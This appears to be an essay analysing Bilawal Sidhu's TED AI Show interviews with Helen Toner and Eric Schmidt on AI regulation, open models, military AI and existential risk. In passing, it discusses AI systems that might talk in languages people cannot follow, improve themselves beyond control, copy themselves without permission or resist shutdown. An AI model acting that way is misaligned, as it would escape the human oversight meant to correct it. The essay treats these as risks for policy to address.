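Sidhu's clearest statement on regulation comes from *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), the second episode of the podcast The TED AI Show. The guest, Helen Toner, works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner soon resigned. Sidhu had assumed from the news coverage that she was a pessimist or was using safety as a cover for seeking power. He changed his mind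 after meeting her at the TED conference in Vancouver.

### Toner's account and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and Toner explained that its board existed to put the public good ahead of profit. She said Altman had made that job harder for years by withholding information and sometimes lying. By her account, the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he kept presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company. She said he also gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well the processes worked.

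In October 2023 two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman either. Toner said they spoke of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots to support their complaints. She said that late that month Altman lied to other directors to get her removed over a research paper she had co-written, which seemed to favour OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The four directors who dismissed him told almost nobody beforehand, because they expected him to undermine the board if he found out.

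Sidhu asked why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. Toner said employees had been led to believe that the company would collapse unless he returned at once. Some stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming share sale, and others feared he would retaliate against anyone who opposed him.

Sidhu's team sent Altman a transcript a couple of hours before finishing the episode. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied, and Sidhu read his statement in full. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. He added that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

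This reply does not refute most of Toner's account. She had said the board fired Altman because it could not trust him, which is compatible with the review's findings. Taylor did not deny that the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and he did not mention the fund. The 95 percent figure counts against the old board only if employees felt free to refuse, and Toner had already argued that many did not. Still, Toner's account is one side of a bitter dispute, and Sidhu did not ask her for evidence.

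Sidhu said the affair showed why trusting technology companies to govern themselves can go wrong, "which is why we need external rules and regulations." That lesson holds whether Toner or Taylor was right. If Toner was right, a board with the power to fire its chief executive could not supervise him and was replaced when it tried. If Taylor was right, a few directors nearly wrecked a leading AI company without good reason.

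### What kind of rules

Toner did not want a single law for everything called AI. She did not mind if Spotify chose songs badly for her, but she thought a person refused a loan or parole by an algorithm needs a way to challenge the decision. She said that much of the necessary law already exists, including laws against discrimination, and that the agencies that enforce it may mainly need more staff or slightly wider powers.

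For the most advanced systems, she favoured measures that help governments see what is happening. Her example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies training such systems to report certain information to the government but did not require them to ask permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In his closing remarks, Sidhu said he had expected Toner to want as many laws as possible but found her more balanced. He agreed with her that policy can check "perverse economic incentives" without crippling innovation. Sidhu, who invests in AI companies himself, said technologists understand the systems better than lawmakers do but also have a profit motive.

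The only measure Sidhu criticized by name was an Indian advisory that, as he described it, required regulators to approve every AI model before anyone deployed it in the country. He called this "totally unrealistic" and noted that India had reversed it after a backlash. His objection to approving every model is convincing, because a shop adapting a small chatbot would need the same approval as OpenAI. It is much weaker against a rule that covers only the few most powerful models, an option he did not discuss. He also told people in technology who refuse to deal with regulators that their refusal would only produce more bad laws.

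Sidhu mostly raised everyday dangers with Toner. Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, had used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing its parent company. A camera in a coffee shop tracked how long each customer stayed and how many drinks each barista made. Criminals had cloned voices to convince families that a relative had been kidnapped. Toner thought the law should restrict private facial recognition more tightly, but she expected the public to learn to recognize the scams within about five years.

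Existential risk came up only in passing. Toner, a former OpenAI director, mentioned the debate about it, then turned to Kamala Harris's point that losing health cover because of an algorithm's mistake can be existential for an elderly person. Sidhu did not ask Toner whether AI might escape control.

Toner described one way humanity could slowly lose control. In the film *WALL-E*, people drift in reclining chairs while machines feed and entertain them. She feared a similar future in which companies sell people what they want in the moment and machines with no idea of a meaningful life gradually take over most of the important decisions. If humanity could never regain control of those decisions, this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Sidhu compared the entertainment to junk food but did not respond to the point about decisions. However, he ended the episode by urging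 technologists and governments to talk, "if only to avoid that WALL-E dystopia."

### Eric Schmidt at TED

Sidhu asked about catastrophe more directly in April 2025, when he interviewed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt on stage at TED. TED's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development* records the conversation. Earlier that week, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had urged AI labs to stop developing agents. Sidhu pointed out that the labs, and apparently Schmidt, saw agents as the next frontier, and asked what the right decision was.

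Schmidt called Bengio's concerns legitimate but said that stopping "in a globally competitive market doesn't really work." He preferred to let the work continue under observation and stop it if agents began talking to each other in a language people could not follow, or if a system improved itself beyond anyone's control, gained direct access to weapons, or copied itself without permission.

He then told the audience that Sidhu agreed about guardrails, saying the two had discussed it. The audience applauded, and Sidhu moved on to his next question without confirming the claim. This is weak evidence of Sidhu's opinion, and almost everyone in the debate supports guardrails.

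Sidhu could have asked who would unplug the machine. If competition prevents a company from pausing now, it will put even more pressure on a company whose system has just started to improve itself while a rival is a few months behind. Schmidt's plan requires companies to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Later, Sidhu described a hopeful future of "radical abundance" in which AI reaches recursive self-improvement, repeatedly making itself better. Schmidt had listed uncontrolled recursive self-improvement as a reason to unplug a machine, but neither man said how anyone would distinguish it from the hopeful version.

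When Sidhu asked about military uses, Schmidt cited US defence directive 3000.09, which he said keeps a human in the loop. He called this a line that nobody should cross, and Sidhu did not challenge the answer. The directive is looser than Schmidt suggested. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which need not mean that a person approves each shot. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who worked on the directive at the Pentagon, described a further problem in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. As armies automate, combat may become too fast for people to follow, which would put an army that keeps humans in the loop at a disadvantage. Scharre considers human control essential, but he says nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at such speed.

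Schmidt's most alarming scenario was a race between two countries toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One country is six months ahead, and its AI programmers are improving the system faster and faster, so the other can never catch up. The trailing country tries to steal the code, then to sabotage the model, and if both fail, it bombs the data centre. Schmidt said that people in nuclear-armed states were already discussing such attacks and that the danger was probably five years away.

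Schmidt had also said that the United States should embrace open models, which anyone can download and run. Sidhu did press him on this, asking whether releasing them would simply help adversaries move faster. It was a good question, because an open model gives a country that is behind much of what it would otherwise have to steal. Schmidt called the problem "wicked" and said that much of the computer industry had grown out of open research. He admitted that he did not know what would happen if a dangerous open model reached a terrorist like Osama bin Laden. The industry's consensus at the time was that open models were not yet dangerous on a national scale, though he could see them becoming so. Schmidt did not resolve the contradiction, and Sidhu moved on.

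Sidhu next asked Schmidt about a worry he had already raised with Toner. He said that the solution to preventing *1984* "often sounds a lot like '1984'", because keeping terrorists from misusing AI might require a surveillance state. Schmidt replied that people can prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are, a technique Sidhu identified as zero-knowledge proofs. This lets a website keep out bots while protecting users' privacy, but it doesn't stop terrorists, who can also prove they are human.

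Toner had given a better answer a year earlier. Sidhu had told her that nobody could recall the open models already in circulation, or control their use, without a monitoring program on every computer. She replied that there was plenty of room between anarchy and *1984*. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has removed some that it considered dangerous or offensive, which reduced their use. Social networks can suppress illegal images even if they cannot stop people from making them. Both methods work well when the harm depends on many people using or seeing something, but badly against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since one malicious person with a copy may be enough.

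Schmidt closed by advising people to adopt AI quickly or become irrelevant. TED Talks Daily's *The AI revolution is underhyped* also presents the interview as a reason for everyone to engage with the technology. Sidhu did not ask how this advice fitted with the bombing of data centres. The two can be consistent, since one person who refuses to use AI falls behind without making the world any safer. But that is an argument for governments to act together, and Schmidt said little about how they might.

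### Generals, companies and the United Nations

Sidhu had interviewed guests on related subjects throughout the podcast's first season. In November 2024, according to My Podcast Data, he interviewed Kathleen Fisher, an office director at DARPA, the agency that develops new technology for the American military. They discussed AI's effect on weapons and national security. His three interviews about open models were all with people who distribute them: a vice president of Meta, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, and the founders of the image-model site Civitai. These guests know the subject well, but they have an obvious interest in the answer to the question Sidhu later asked Schmidt.

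In September 2024, Sidhu discussed company power with Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who studies global risk. Their conversation covered *Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations report that had just come out. Bremmer was not a neutral reviewer, since he was one of the 39 experts on the body behind the report, according to *Can the UN get the world to agree on AI safety* from his own company, GZERO Media.

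Bremmer goes further than Sidhu in remarks published by GZERO Media, where he says that technology companies have a kind of sovereignty over AI. He wants both companies and governments to take part in governing it, though without equal votes. He has a point, because a government that cannot inspect or even understand a model depends on the company that made it. But a permanent role would also help the largest companies write rules that keep out competitors. Sidhu raised this danger with Toner, who wanted the companies to take part as long as independent groups had the money to challenge them.

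In April 2025, The TED AI Show's feed also carried *The magic intelligence in the sky*, an episode about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The episode came from *Good Robot*, a series that Julia Longoria hosted for Vox, so it isn't evidence of Sidhu's views.

Sidhu does not take a position on human extinction in his conversations with Toner, Schmidt and Radoff. He does not estimate its likelihood, support or oppose a pause, or endorse any particular law. His strongest statement in his own voice is that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, could be "very, very disruptive." He told his listeners that there are good reasons for a company to keep its code private, but this does not amount to support for banning the release of open models.

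### Somewhere in the middle

Sidhu told Radoff that each expert he interviewed had one story about AI going well and another about it going badly, and that reality is usually a mix of the two. He applied the same idea to Google's smart glasses, saying that half the people who saw a demonstration wanted a pair immediately, the other half saw the death of privacy, and the answer was "somewhere weirdly in the middle."

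For most technology this is a good guess. Facial recognition helps the police catch criminals, but Toner told Sidhu about a woman, eight months pregnant, who was jailed because of a false match and had contractions in her cell. A sensible law can keep much of the benefit while reducing the harm, and legislators can amend it if the first version is poor.

Extinction does not mix with good outcomes in this way, because nobody would be left to enjoy them. Believing that a mixed future is most likely also does not settle how careful to be. A person can be 98 percent sure of a mixed future and still think that policy should be based on the other 2 percent.

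Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on the size of that risk, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and a one-year delay would reduce this chance by a tenth. On average, the delay would save eight million lives. But if AI would also bring the medical advances Schmidt hopes for and prevent ten million deaths a year, more people would die because of the delay than would be saved by it. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent instead, the delay would save sixteen million lives and clearly be worth it, even without counting future generations. Two people could therefore agree with everything Sidhu says about mixed outcomes and still disagree about delaying AI because they estimate the risk differently.

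The middle also depends on which extremes one starts from. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, the journalist Andy Mills describes a camp between the people most alarmed about AI and those who want to accelerate it, and says it has its own position rather than one halfway between them. A middle position on policy is not a halfway measure either. Stopping half of the laboratories would be a waste if the fear of superintelligence is groundless, and if superintelligence would kill everyone, it would only determine which laboratory caused it.

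### Waiting or acting early

Sidhu trusts his forecasts only six to twelve months ahead, and most laws take longer than that to write and pass. His uncertainty could therefore justify either waiting until the dangers are clearer or acting before they arrive.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, makes a good case for waiting to regulate AI, partly because his argument does not assume that AI is weak. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research is a real threat. Yet he thinks a democratic government is meant to respond to needs the public already feels. Lawmakers who act earlier have to guess what the technology will look like. A law based on Sidhu's early 2023 expectations about AI video would have been out of date within two years. A bad law can also be hard to remove once large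 companies have adapted to it and smaller ones have given up.

The case for precaution starts from the same mistake. The technology arrived sooner than Sidhu expected, and a government that waits for clear evidence could also be late. People harmed by scams or biased algorithms would suffer until the law caught up, but there may be no chance to catch up with a system that nobody can shut down. Nate Soares argues in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes, and he wants the United States, China and other countries to stop it together.

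Schmidt's point about competition is a strong objection to one laboratory or country stopping alone. It is weaker against Soares, who wants the competitors to stop at the same time. They would still have to check on one another, which brings back Sidhu's worry about *1984*. But Schmidt himself told Sidhu that the largest data centres would use as much power as cities, and inspectors can find buildings like that without looking at anyone's laptop. Inspections would not work for models that people have already downloaded, or if researchers learn to train dangerous ones with much less computing power.

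Sidhu's uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait where mistakes are easy to correct, and to take precautions where they may be permanent. It justifies finding out more before the dangerous systems exist, but does not by itself justify a worldwide halt, which could lead to millions of deaths if the medical hopes are right and the fears are wrong. In TED Tech's *How to govern AI even if it's hard to predict*, Toner argues that governments can make good policy now without knowing where AI is going. The reporting rule she described to Sidhu is a good example, since it puts little burden on companies, doesn't stop anyone from building a model, and could give a government some warning that Sidhu's twelve months are running out.
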